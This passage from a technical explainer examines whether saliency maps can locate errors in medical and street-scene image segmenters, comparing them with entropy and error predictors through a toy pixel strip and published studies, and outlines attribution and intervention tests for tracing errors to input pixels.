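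This case is artificial, because real segmenters also use the surroundings of each pixel. The last row of the table adds a little context by making each logit the average of the inputs at that pixel and its two neighbours, with inputs chosen to keep the probabilities the same. Pixel 3, an error, now has a saliency of 0.33, but so does pixel 8, which is correct. The missed object still has zero saliency, and the AUROC is 0.44. In a deep network, a pixel's influence can extend much further and in irregular ways, so a saliency map might happen to highlight an error. But the strip shows that a saliency map can describe the model accurately without being a good guide to its errors.

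### Why the bright areas and the errors differ

A missed object has no predicted region to explain. A saliency map for the mask shows what supported the labels in it, so a missed object is highlighted only if it served as context for something else. Entropy also failed to reveal the missed object on the strip, but it has a value everywhere. It is high at pixel 3, where the segmenter was undecided and chose background, while the saliency there is zero. Explaining a region drawn by hand doesn't help find the error, because whoever draws the region has already found it.

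The evidence behind a wrong label may also lie outside the mislabelled object. In Hoyer and colleagues' photograph of a cow labelled as a horse, the saliency map was bright on the surroundings, so anyone using it to locate the error would have checked there instead of on the cow. Saliency outside an object is not necessarily a sign of a mistake, either. A segmenter has to use the bicycle to tell a rider from a pedestrian, so a good saliency map for a correctly labelled rider may be bright on the bicycle.

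Rescaling also hides differences in strength between maps. Display software usually stretches each map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, so even the map for a flawless mask has a bright spot. If we explained pixels 5 and 7 of the strip in separate maps, pixel 7's saliency of 0.41 would look as strong as pixel 5's 3.48. Removing the rescaling doesn't necessarily make values comparable. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, question whether a score of 5 in one sample is equivalent to a 5 in another. In their earlier tests, which used logical formulas instead of images, many methods gave scores above zero to inputs that couldn't affect the answer, and these scores sometimes varied strongly. A low positive score may therefore not indicate that an input affected the answer.

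Low resolution is a particular problem for boundary errors. If each value in the map covers 16 by 16 pixels, a boundary error two pixels wide that runs the length of such a cell fills an eighth of it, so flagging the whole cell would flag seven correct pixels for every wrong one. In chest X-rays, heatmaps from classifiers are also generally worst at locating findings that are small or have complicated shapes.

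One might still hope to find errors by looking for places where the map and the mask disagree. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) gives an idea of how many false alarms that would cause. It applies thresholds to heatmaps from a network that classifies brain tumours and compares the resulting shapes with the annotated tumours:

| Saliency method | Dice | IoU |
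|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.384 | 0.259 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.157 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.236 | 0.155 |

The paper attributes the remaining mismatch mainly to the coarse resolution of the maps. Even if a segmenter had outlined all these tumours perfectly, the best of the three heatmaps would still disagree with the mask on 74% of the area that either covers, on average. A heatmap made for a segmenter may fit better, since the segmenter has learned to draw outlines. But the deletion benchmark above, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), had similar mismatches in its failure cases, which would look like segmentation errors even if the mask were correct.

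### When the right evidence leads to the wrong answer

A network can use the correct part of the image and still misinterpret it. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, give an example from visual question answering, where a network answers questions about photographs. Asked what kind of truck was in a picture, the network answered "pickup", but it was a dump truck. The heatmap was bright on the truck, where a person would look.

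The heatmaps showed attention weights, which determine how strongly the network combines information from different parts of its input. Ray and colleagues measured each map's relevance as its rank correlation with a map of where people looked to answer the same question. Relevance averaged 0.32 when the network answered correctly and 0.31 when it answered incorrectly, so it was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

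Users nevertheless treated relevance as a sign of correctness. Ray and colleagues asked people to predict whether the network would answer correctly, and paid a bonus for accuracy. Separate groups saw no map, the usual attention map, or one of two improved attention maps together with an "error map":

| What the group saw | Accuracy, all questions | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
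|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Usual attention map | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Attention map selected for helpfulness, and error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Attention map trained on human attention, and error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

The usual attention map didn't help. To make error maps, Ray and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether the first would fail, then applied Grad-CAM to its failure score to highlight the regions that contributed to a prediction of failure. An error map is still a saliency map, but it explains the output of a network trained on past mistakes. The error map's average relevance was 0.28 when the answer was wrong and 0.21 when it was right, a much clearer difference than for attention.

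Users' accuracy rose by only about three percentage points, although the paper's summary reports an improvement of 30%. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the error maps, because both groups that saw them also had better attention maps. In the third row, users were better at spotting failures but worse at recognising correct answers, so part of the change may simply be greater suspicion.

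The failure predictor was about 70% accurate by itself, while people who saw its heatmap were 60% accurate. Showing them the prediction directly would probably have helped more. There is even less reason to turn such a prediction into a saliency map in segmentation, because an error predictor already gives a value for every pixel.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found a related problem in a network that sorted photographs into birds and dogs. They flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. For each of these images, they compared the resulting network's saliency map with that of a network trained on the correct labels. The structural similarity of the two maps (near 0 for unrelated images, 1 for identical ones) was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods tested. A photograph of a bird could therefore produce much the same saliency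 map whether the network had learned to call it a bird or a dog.

Structural similarity measures how alike two maps look, but maps can look alike even when their pixels rank in a different order. In another test, networks trained on different data produced maps for a picture of clothing. For plain gradients, the structural similarity was 0.57–0.70, but the rank correlation was practically zero. A computer might therefore detect differences that a person would miss. The test with flipped labels is still evidence against judging a label by looking at the map.

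The same researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a dog-breed classifier and gave them the images, predictions and saliency maps. Participants rejected networks trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2 on a five-point scale, but they relied overwhelmingly on the predictions, where they could see that the breed was wrong. Judging a model by its predictions is less likely to work for medical scans, where errors may be difficult to recognise.

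### Saliency in the wrong place as a sign of a bad model

Saliency away from the object most plausibly indicates a problem when a network relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray that happens to go with the right answer in the training data. In the bird and dog study, Adebayo and colleagues placed all birds in front of a sky and all dogs in front of bamboo. The trained network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, and the saliency maps highlighted the background. A saliency map can therefore reveal this sort of shortcut, at least to someone who already suspects it. Even when the maps highlighted the background, some participants recommended the network.

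But maps can also highlight a shortcut that the network doesn't use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. Some networks learned to rely on an added tag, and others didn't. The researchers counted a network as reliant if adding the tag to new images changed its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened no more than 10% of the time.

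They then compared the saliency maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity was 0.47–0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.41–0.81 for networks that ignored it. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal network's maps were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the reliant network's (0.71). A tag highlighted in a saliency map was therefore weak evidence that the network had used it.

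The maps also didn't reliably warn people about a shortcut they hadn't been told to look for. In a study with 200 participants, those who saw no explanation gave both the network that relied on the shortcut and the normal network a median recommendation of 4 out of 5. With saliency maps, the rating of the network that relied on the shortcut fell to 3, but people still didn't reject it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score the detection of unknown shortcuts, and claims in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for this. Even if some methods succeed, finding a shortcut doesn't identify the pixels that a segmenter has mislabelled.

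Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested from the opposite direction whether better-placed saliency goes with better predictions. They built two chest X-ray tasks with a misleading pattern in the training data. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the sick patients in training came from one of two image collections, and the test set reversed this. For pneumonia, the same was true of the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The researchers then tried several ways of training a classifier to ignore everything outside a relevant region:

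- The "masked" method shuffles the pixels outside the region during training.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal features for the original image and for the shuffled one.
- GradMask penalises saliency outside the region.

They measured how well each network diagnosed the test patients, and how much its saliency maps overlapped with the relevant region. The table shows results for plain input gradients:

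| Training method | Heart: AUROC | Heart: saliency IoU | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: saliency IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

On the heart task, the masked method gave the best diagnoses, although its saliency was no better placed than after ordinary training. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 without improving the saliency maps, and the overlap fell by half or more with two other saliency methods. GradMask had the best-placed saliency but diagnosed no better than chance, so a doctor choosing a pneumonia model by its heatmaps would have picked it over the more accurate ActDiff.

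The inference did hold in a synthetic task where the network had to count crosses and the shortcut was a misleading box in a corner: saliency on the crosses was associated with correct answers. This suggests that saliency is most useful when the shortcut lies outside the relevant region. A difference in scanner brightness or X-ray angle affects the whole image, so the network can pick it up inside the relevant region too.

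Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets with very large shifts between training and test images. Their "relevant region" for the heart was just a circle that excluded the edges of the image. Like the studies by Adebayo and colleagues, theirs is about classifiers, and it compares whole networks rather than the pixels of one mask. It is evidence that well-placed saliency does not always mean a correct output, but it does not directly test whether saliency finds segmentation errors.

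### Entropy doesn't use the reference mask either

The entropy map finds errors, but this argument may seem to rule it out too. If an annotator redrew the reference mask of the strip, the errors would move, but neither the saliency map nor the entropy map would change.

If a segmenter's probabilities are calibrated, a pixel it labels foreground with a probability of 0.60 has a 40% chance of being wrong. A saliency of 0.41 means only that the pixel contributed 0.41 to some score. That value can be correct whether all such pixels are mislabeled or none are, so it doesn't measure the chance of error.

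One could use labelled images to measure how often pixels with a given saliency are wrong, and take that rate as their error probability. The result would be an error predictor with saliency as its input.

Hasany and colleagues trained a second model on features of their saliency maps to judge whether a whole segmentation is correct when no reference mask is available. They assumed that maps for wrong predictions may look different from maps for correct ones. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, a 2024 study, examines whether absolute saliency values can separate true lesions from false ones. Neither approach identifies the wrong pixels within a region.

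Saliency could plausibly add information that entropy lacks. In Hoyer and colleagues' street scene, the bicycle was not salient for the cyclist's upper body, which the segmenter wrongly labelled "person". A second network could learn to treat a missing contribution like this as a sign of error, but it would need many examples of correct and incorrect labels.

### An aneurysm study in which saliency and errors went together

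The best evidence for the other side comes from a segmentation study, *Dissecting Model Failures in Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Segmentation through Explainability-Driven Analysis* (Sakib, Roby and colleagues, 2026). It used 147 CT scans of aneurysms (dangerous bulges in the body's main artery), with 9,037 annotated slices. The segmenter was based on the Segment Anything Model, a large pretrained network. On difficult slices, it often marked nearby vessels or spilled into surrounding tissue.

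The researchers computed a map much like Seg-Grad-CAM from the last block of the encoder. Let $\phi_i$ be the saliency at pixel $i$ and $y_i$ the reference label. Their focus misalignment index is the share of saliency outside the true target:

$$\text{FMI} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \phi_i\, y_i}{\sum_i \phi_i}.$$

On slices where the segmenter failed, this index was high and little of the saliency lay near the true boundary. Sakib and colleagues describe the rank correlation between the index and one minus Dice as "strongly positive", but give no coefficient. They conclude that misplaced focus predicts segmentation error.

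Most of their measures can't predict anything for a new patient, however, because they need the reference mask:

| Measure | What it compares | Needs the reference mask? |
|---|---|---|
| Focus misalignment | saliency and reference mask | yes |
| Saliency leakage | saliency and reference mask | yes |
| Probability leakage | predicted probabilities and reference mask | yes |
| Boundary coverage | saliency and reference contour | yes |
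| Divergence | saliency and predicted probabilities | no |
| Slice consistency | predicted contours in neighbouring slices | no |

Focus misalignment and saliency leakage are also the same quantity, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so they count as one finding. Anyone who has the reference mask can compute the true error map without saliency.

Of the two measures that remain, slice consistency doesn't involve saliency at all. It is the distance between the predicted contours in neighbouring slices, and a sudden jump suggests that the mask is wrong in at least one of them. That leaves the divergence. To compute it, one rescales the saliency map and the probability map so that each adds up to 1, giving $\tilde\phi$ and $\tilde p$. With $m$ as the average of the two,

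$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\tilde\phi \,\|\, m),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier comparison of ensemble members. The result is 0 if the two maps have the same distribution, and grows as they move apart. Sakib and colleagues report that it too had a strongly positive correlation with error, measured as one minus IoU, again without a number.

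This could be a useful warning for a new scan, but computing the map may require a reference mask, which a new scan doesn't have. The paper doesn't define the output that its saliency maps explain, and it describes the maps as "driven by the current loss". If this is the training loss, computing it requires the reference mask. A clinic would have to compute the map for the predicted mask instead, and the correlation might then be different.

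The size of the target may account for some of the correlation too. The saliency map is enlarged from a coarse grid, so its bright area can't shrink as far as a small target can. When the aneurysm is small, more of the saliency will fall outside it and the divergence will tend to be higher. Dice and IoU are also usually lower for small targets, because a one-pixel error along the edge affects a larger share of the area. Comparing slices with targets of similar size would show whether any correlation remains.

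Focus misalignment is also a poor measure of missing tissue. On the strip, the gradient-times-input map has an index of only 0.04, although the mask has a Dice score of 0.6, because nearly all the saliency is on correctly labelled pixels. The one false positive accounts for the whole 0.04, and the three false negatives don't affect it. The index is more sensitive to a segmenter that marks too much, which fits the spills into nearby tissue that Sakib and colleagues observed.

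They then trained a new version of the segmenter with several changes, one of which was that its saliency had to agree with its predictions. On the difficult slices, IoU for the outer wall rose from 78.4% to 95.0% with all the changes, and to 93.3% without the saliency guidance. For the inner channel through which blood flows, it rose from 82.1% to 94.6% with all the changes, and to 90.0% without the guidance. Saliency guidance helped, but most of the improvement was possible without it, which makes it harder to argue that misplaced saliency was the main cause of the errors.

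Each of these measures also gives only one number per slice. A radiologist might use a high divergence to decide which slice to check, but couldn't use it to find which part of the outline is wrong.

### The missing test

No published study seems to score saliency maps pixel by pixel against a segmenter's errors, as researchers routinely do with uncertainty maps. The case against using saliency to locate errors therefore rests on how the maps work and on experiments with other tasks. A direct test might still find that some saliency method does better than expected.

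Such a test would need a careful baseline, because a saliency map can easily appear to work. Most errors lie along the edges of objects, and a map for an object is usually bright around that object. It will therefore rank many errors above distant background without containing any information about what went wrong. Adding the 88 pixels of easy background to the strip shows how large this effect can be:

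| Map | AUROC, 12 pixels | AUROC, 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, if each logit averages three pixels | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| The mask itself | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.72 | 0.98 |

On the longer strip, both saliency maps do better than chance. But gradient times input does no better than a copy of the mask, and the other map is a blurred copy of the mask. The baselines should therefore include both entropy and the mask blurred to the saliency map's resolution. The scores recommended earlier for error maps would also suit this test.

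Another useful test would be to train two error predictors with the same architecture, using out-of-fold masks. Both would receive the image, the mask and the probabilities. One would also receive the saliency map and the other the blurred mask, so that they have the same number of inputs. If the predictor with the saliency map found more errors on new images, especially non-boundary errors, the saliency map would contain information about errors that the other inputs don't readily provide.

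## Tracing an error back to the input pixels behind it

A saliency map for a class score is a poor guide to where the mask is wrong, but attribution can still help to explain an error that someone has already located. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a suspect region $R$ of the mask, using a predicted error map, an uncertainty map or, if there is one, the reference mask.
2. Choose a number that stands for the error in $R$. With a reference mask, this can be the segmenter's loss summed over $R$. Without one, it can be the region's summed entropy or its summed predicted error.
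3. Attribute that number to the input pixels, for example with gradients or by hiding parts of the image.
4. Change the pixels that the attribution highlights, run the segmenter again and check whether the mask in $R$ improves.

The attribution has to cover the whole image because the cause may lie outside $R$, as it did when a segmenter labelled the cow as a horse.

### How the chosen number changes the map

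For a two-class segmenter, let $z_i$ be the logit at pixel $i$, $p_i$ the foreground probability and $y_i$ the reference label. The loss and the entropy of the region are

$$L_R = -\sum_{i \in R}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big], \qquad H_R = \sum_{i \in R} H(p_i).$$

Seg-Grad-CAM, which Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020) introduced in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, starts from the class score instead, the sum of the logits in the region. All three gradients have the same form. For an input pixel $x_j$,

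$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{i \in R} w_i\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j},$$

where $Q$ is the chosen number and only the weights $w_i$ depend on the choice. Since $p_i$ changes by $p_i(1-p_i)$ per unit of $z_i$, the weights on the 12-pixel strip are:

| Number to explain | Weight $w_i$ | Pixel 3 (missed edge) | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | Pixel 7 (false positive) | Pixel 10 (missed object) |
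|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss | $p_i - y_i$ | −0.60 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.60 | −0.97 |
| Entropy (bits) | $-z_i\,p_i(1-p_i)/\ln 2$ | 0.14 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.29 | −0.14 | 0.15 |

Suppose $R$ is pixels 3–7, which include the first object and both of its edge errors. The class score gives all five pixels equal weight, so its map mostly explains the three correct ones. The loss puts 87% of its weight on the two errors and gives them opposite signs, so its map shows what pushed the score too low at pixel 3 and too high at pixel 7.

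The loss makes less difference if every pixel in $R$ is wrong in the same way. Both pixels of the missed object have a weight of −0.97, so the loss map for that region is its class-score map multiplied by −0.97. For a single pixel, all three maps have the same pattern.

With more than two classes, the loss map differs from an ordinary map for one class even for a single pixel, because the weight for each class $c$ is $p_i^c - y_i^c$. If the segmenter labelled a cow as a horse, the loss map would combine what raised the "horse" score with what lowered the "cow" score. An ordinary map for "horse" leaves out what lowered the "cow" score.

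Entropy needs no reference mask, but a plain gradient map of entropy can miss both the most uncertain pixels and the most serious mistakes. In the region of pixels 3–7, pixel 6, which is correct, gets the largest weight, and the two errors get only 31% of the total. At a pixel with $p = 0.5$, where entropy peaks, the weight is exactly zero because a small change in $p$ hardly affects the entropy. The weight is also small for a confident error such as pixel 10.

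The third option is the summed predicted error, $E_R = \sum_{i \in R} r_i$. An error predictor receives the image and the segmenter's probabilities, so an input pixel can affect its output by two routes:

$$\frac{dE_R}{dx_j} = \sum_{i \in R}\Big(\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial x_j} + \sum_k \frac{\partial r_i}{\partial p_k}\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_j}\Big).$$

Only the second term passes through the segmenter. If the error predictor responds to a dark patch that had no influence on the mask, the first term still highlights the patch. The two terms are therefore worth computing separately, because the first shows which pixels affect the predicted error directly and the second shows which pixels affect it by changing the segmenter's probabilities.

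### Uncertainty attribution in classifiers

Researchers have developed better ways of attributing entropy than the plain gradient, but for classifiers, which have a single uncertainty value for the whole image. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, avoid the zero gradient at the peak by following the entropy along a path of images. The path starts at an image $x^0$ about which the classifier is almost certain and ends at the real image $x$. Each pixel gets credit for the rise in entropy that its own changes cause along the way:

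$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i a_i = H(x) - H(x^0) \approx H(x),$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at the end. If the entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit, the method has a full bit to distribute, even though the gradient at the end point is zero.

The choice of path affects the result. Integrated gradients usually follows a straight line from a blank image, and the images in between look unlike anything in the training data. Perez and colleagues instead train a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses images into short codes and decodes codes back into images. They search for a code that decodes to an image resembling the original, but one that the classifier labels with almost no uncertainty. They then move in a straight line from that code to the original image's code. The decoded images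 along this line remain fairly realistic.

To test the maps, they blurred the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how far entropy fell. For a classifier that detects smiles in face photographs, entropy at the 5% mark of the test fell by 32% with these maps, compared with 18% for integrated gradients with the same kind of starting image and 8% with its usual one. On handwritten digits, the straight path did equally well with a good starting image. Perez and colleagues warn that such results depend heavily on the strength of the blur.

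The starting image must have the same predicted class as the original, which is a further problem for tracing errors. If that class is wrong, the path begins at an image that the classifier confidently assigns to the wrong class, so the map explains why the classifier's confidence in that class isn't even higher. If the image is labelled, one could require a starting image in the correct class instead.

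*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* uses an ensemble to trace uncertainty back to the input pixels, without a generative model or a search. It divides the uncertainty first among the class probabilities, then among the logits of each network in the ensemble, and finally among the pixels. The shares at each stage add up to the total uncertainty. The division uses normalised gradients to avoid the very small values that make plain uncertainty gradients noisy.

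In tests on four collections of small images, the method blurred at most 2% or 5% of the pixels. The ensemble's mutual information fell by up to 61% on average, compared with 58% for the best alternative and 54% for plain gradients. The lead was narrow, and a variant of integrated gradients did better on two of the collections. The pixels' shares of the uncertainty would add up to the right total even if the uncertainty were spread evenly over all pixels, so the correct total is not evidence for the map.

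Blurring tests are also limited because they measure certainty rather than correctness. A classifier can become more certain of a wrong answer when part of the image disappears.

*Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) separates missing evidence from conflicting evidence. Its classifier outputs evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. With $S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$, the belief in class $k$ is $b_k = e_k/S$. The remainder, $K/S$, is the vacuity, which is high when there is little evidence for any class. If the classifier splits its belief about a photograph of a cat between "cat" (0.35) and "dog" (0.37), the evidence is conflicting, because both classes are well supported.

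To turn vacuity into a map, they compute a saliency map $A_k$ for each class, scale it and subtract the belief-weighted sum from 1:

$$u(x,y) = 1 - \sum_k b_k\,A_k(x,y).$$

A pixel that isn't salient for any class gets the map's maximum value of 1, even if the classifier is certain about the image. High values therefore mark pixels that gave the classifier no evidence, which may just be an empty corner of the image. The map of conflict is more useful for tracing an error because it highlights pixels that are salient for two or more competing classes.

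Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their maps spread one global uncertainty over the image and don't evaluate regions independently. The classifier might be nearly certain when shown only a dog's face but less certain when shown only its half-hidden body, yet the method only distributes the beliefs computed for the whole image. They suggest, but haven't tested, cutting the image into 50–100 segments and running the classifier on each one separately, which would take 50–100 runs per image.

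### What a segmentation version would need

A segmenter avoids part of this difficulty because it already has an uncertainty value for every output pixel. Adding up the values in $R$ gives a regional uncertainty without any spreading. One would still need to attribute that sum to the input, and two things make this difficult:

- A path method needs a starting image in which the segmenter is certain about $R$ while everything else changes as little as possible. The generative model must be able to redraw a small lesion without blurring it away.
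- Attributing the disagreement of an ensemble means computing gradients through every member.

Published tests of uncertainty attribution seem to be limited to classifiers so far. Some segmentation papers use similar terms for different methods. *Uncertainty estimates for semantic segmentation* (2024) describes a gradient-based method in which a large gradient means the network's weights would have to change a lot to accommodate the image. *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2023) computes gradient scores for each pixel using the predicted label or an even mix of all labels instead of a reference mask. The result is another uncertainty map, which shows where the segmentation is uncertain but not which input pixels caused the uncertainty.

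*Uncertainty-Supervised Interpretable and Robust Evidential Segmentation* (2025) makes boundary uncertainty easier to interpret by adding a rule to the training loss, which penalises any pair of boundary pixels in which the one with the sharper image edge has the higher uncertainty. The uncertainty then tends to be high where the image is blurred. Because the training imposed this connection, it doesn't explain why an ordinary segmenter is uncertain.

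### Saliency for one lesion at a time

*Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, mentioned earlier, comes closer to the procedure. It applies attribution to one lesion at a time, then changes the image to see how the segmenter's output changes. The segmenter was a 3D U-Net that detected lesions in two types of brain MRI, FLAIR (where lesions are bright) and MPRAGE (where they are dark).

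For a lesion $\Omega$, the method computes the gradient of every output voxel's logit with respect to every input voxel $v$. It keeps the gradient with the largest magnitude, including its sign, and averages the result over 50 copies of the scan with added noise:

$$M_\Omega[v] = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{n=1}^{50} \frac{\partial z_{v^*}(x_n)}{\partial x_n[v]}, \qquad v^* = \underset{v' \in \Omega}{\arg\max}\left|\frac{\partial z_{v'}(x_n)}{\partial x_n[v]}\right|.$$

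The method takes the maximum over the lesion's voxels. Averaging would give large lesions lower values, because voxels at opposite ends of a lesion hardly affect each other. The method also leaves the values unscaled, so readers can compare them across maps.

The study computed the highest and lowest values of each FLAIR map for four kinds of region. The correct background regions were randomly placed spheres of about the average lesion size.

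| Region | Number | Median highest value | Median lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly found lesion | 3,050 | 2.00 | −0.64 |
| False lesion | 1,818 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Missed lesion | 789 | 1.20 | −0.36 |
| Correct background | 1,010 | 0.47 | −0.25 |

Every pair of groups differed significantly. Peak values for the missed lesions were more than twice those of the background, so the segmenter's scores there were sensitive to the image even though it didn't mark a lesion. But computing the map for a missed lesion requires knowing where it is. The study suggests that a neurologist or an uncertainty map could supply the location, which corresponds to the first step of the procedure.

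The medians don't show how much the groups overlap, so it isn't clear how many false lesions a threshold would catch. Two simpler explanations may also account for part of the difference. The values may partly reflect the segmenter's own probabilities, which would be expected to rise in the same order, from background to missed, false and correct lesions. Lesion size may also contribute, because a maximum over more voxels tends to be higher. If the false lesions were smaller than the real ones, their peaks would be lower for that reason alone. Comparing lesions of similar size and mean probability would test both explanations.

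A follow-up, *Exploiting XAI maps to improve MS lesion segmentation and detection in MRI* (2024), used these differences to tell correct lesions from false ones. It fitted a logistic regression to 93 measurements, such as texture and intensity, from each of about 21,000 saliency maps of 72 patients. The test set contained 4,868 predicted lesions from 37 other patients, and 63% of the lesions were real. The paper concludes that saliency maps can help refine the segmenter's predictions. This approach can remove false lesions but can't recover missed ones, because it only examines lesions the segmenter has marked. It would also be useful to know how well the same measurements work when taken from the probability map, which takes less computation.

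Experiments that varied the tissue around a lesion provide more direct evidence about what the segmenter uses. For each of 178 lesions of about average size, the researchers blacked out everything except the lesion, then restored the surrounding tissue in 25 steps, out to a distance of 25 mm. With no surrounding tissue, the segmenter didn't detect the lesions. It detected all of them once 7 mm was restored, and its scores levelled off at 12–15 mm.

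Blacking out the surroundings may itself account for part of these distances. A lesion on a black background is unlike any scan in the training data, and some of the 7 mm may be needed just to move the artificial edge away from the lesion. In a smaller test on ten patients, the researchers copied a lesion into healthy white matter, where the segmenter detected it, and into the empty space outside the skull, where it did not. This supports the conclusion that surroundings matter, and the copy in white matter had no black border around it.

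Running the same experiment on false lesions would trace errors more directly. If a false lesion disappears when the tissue beyond 5 mm is replaced, something in that tissue probably helped cause it.

### Features inside a segmenter that fails

A segmenter's internal features are another place to look for the cause of an error. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, studied MedSAM, a large pretrained medical segmenter, after fine-tuning it to outline tumours. MedSAM divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of 768 numbers at every layer. Individual numbers in such a list are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list $h$ as a combination of a few features from a much larger set:

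$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The autoencoder learns to produce a reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Ma and colleagues trained one autoencoder at each of six layers (1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11), with 1,536 features each. Feature activations are computed for each patch, so one can draw a coarse map of where each feature is active. Some features matched recognisable structures, such as zones of the prostate or the tumour itself, and two radiologists agreed with the labels for a selection of them.

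On prostate MRI, failures had fewer active features than successes, and the features were less strongly active. The group averages were about 1.8 standard deviations apart (Cohen's $d$). Ma and colleagues interpret this as the model "knowing" that it is wrong, but at least part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. In an appendix, they label successes as true positives and failures as false positives. If many of the failures were images without a tumour, we would expect tumour features to be weak in them. The features would then indicate whether a tumour is present, which is useful for catching false alarms but isn't a general signal of error.

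They next trained a classifier, XGBoost, to predict failure from the features of all six layers. It also scores individual patches, so the system can delete the parts of a mask that look like false positives. On the PI-CAI prostate scans, the results were:

| Method | F1 for detecting failures | Dice after correction |
|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, uncorrected | 0.359 | 0.513 |
| Test-time augmentation, 6 views | 0.592 | 0.434 |
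| Classifier on internal features | 0.635 | 0.501 |

F1 combines precision and recall in the same way as Dice, but over cases instead of pixels. The classifier detected failures slightly better than test-time augmentation and did much less damage to the masks. But its correction still lowered Dice slightly on average, from 0.513 to 0.501. The correction can't restore tissue that the masks missed, because it only removes pixels from them.

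Output-based scores, such as entropy and the highest class probability, had a similar trade-off, since raising their F1 by 20 points lowered Dice by 8–10 points. On a second prostate collection, Prostate158, the detector's AUROC was 0.736 without retraining, while those of the output-based scores were between 0.48 and 0.53.

This comparison favours the internal features, because their classifier had learned from labelled failures and the output-based methods had not. Ma and colleagues chose baselines that need no training because hospitals usually receive a finished segmenter. But an error predictor also leaves the segmenter unchanged, so it would have been a fair baseline. The same classifier trained on entropy and probabilities, or on the original 768 numbers without the autoencoder, would also have been fair. Some of the failure labels also came from images the segmenter had trained on,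 where it may make unusually few errors.

### Features that predict failure and features that cause it

A feature can predict failure without contributing to it. For example, a feature that responds to motion blur might be active in many failed scans but have no effect on the mask, because the errors come from other features that the blur also disturbs. This feature would help a classifier predict failure, but switching it off wouldn't fix the mask. Ma and colleagues say their method captures which features occur, but not how they cause the result.

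They did intervene on one feature, 469, which is active on tumours. They amplified it in every patch at layer 11 and let the network finish the segmentation from the altered activations. Dice fell by 0.173, mainly because the mask gained more false positives. Amplifying a random feature raised Dice by 0.035, and passing the activations through the autoencoder unedited raised it by 0.013.

This is good evidence that feature 469 influences the mask. It doesn't show that weak activity in feature 469 caused the original failures, because the intervention created new errors instead of removing old ones. To test that, one could take images of tumours the segmenter missed and raise the feature to the level typical of successful cases, only in the patches containing the tumour. If this restored the missing part of the mask, and equally large changes to other features didn't, then weak activity in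 feature 469 would be part of the reason the segmenter failed.

Even that would not explain what in the input made the feature weak. To find out, one would have to use the feature's activity as the number to attribute in step 3 and then change the pixels that the attribution highlights.

### Repairing the mask, with a control

The check on pixels follows the same logic as the check on features. A deletion test like those described earlier measures how far a score falls, whereas here the outcome is whether wrong labels become right. One changes the highlighted pixels, makes an equally large change somewhere else at the same distance from $R$, and compares the two masks:

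| Highlighted pixels changed | Control pixels changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| error repaired | error remains | the highlighted content contributed to the error |
| error repaired | error repaired | the label was so unstable that almost any change would flip it |
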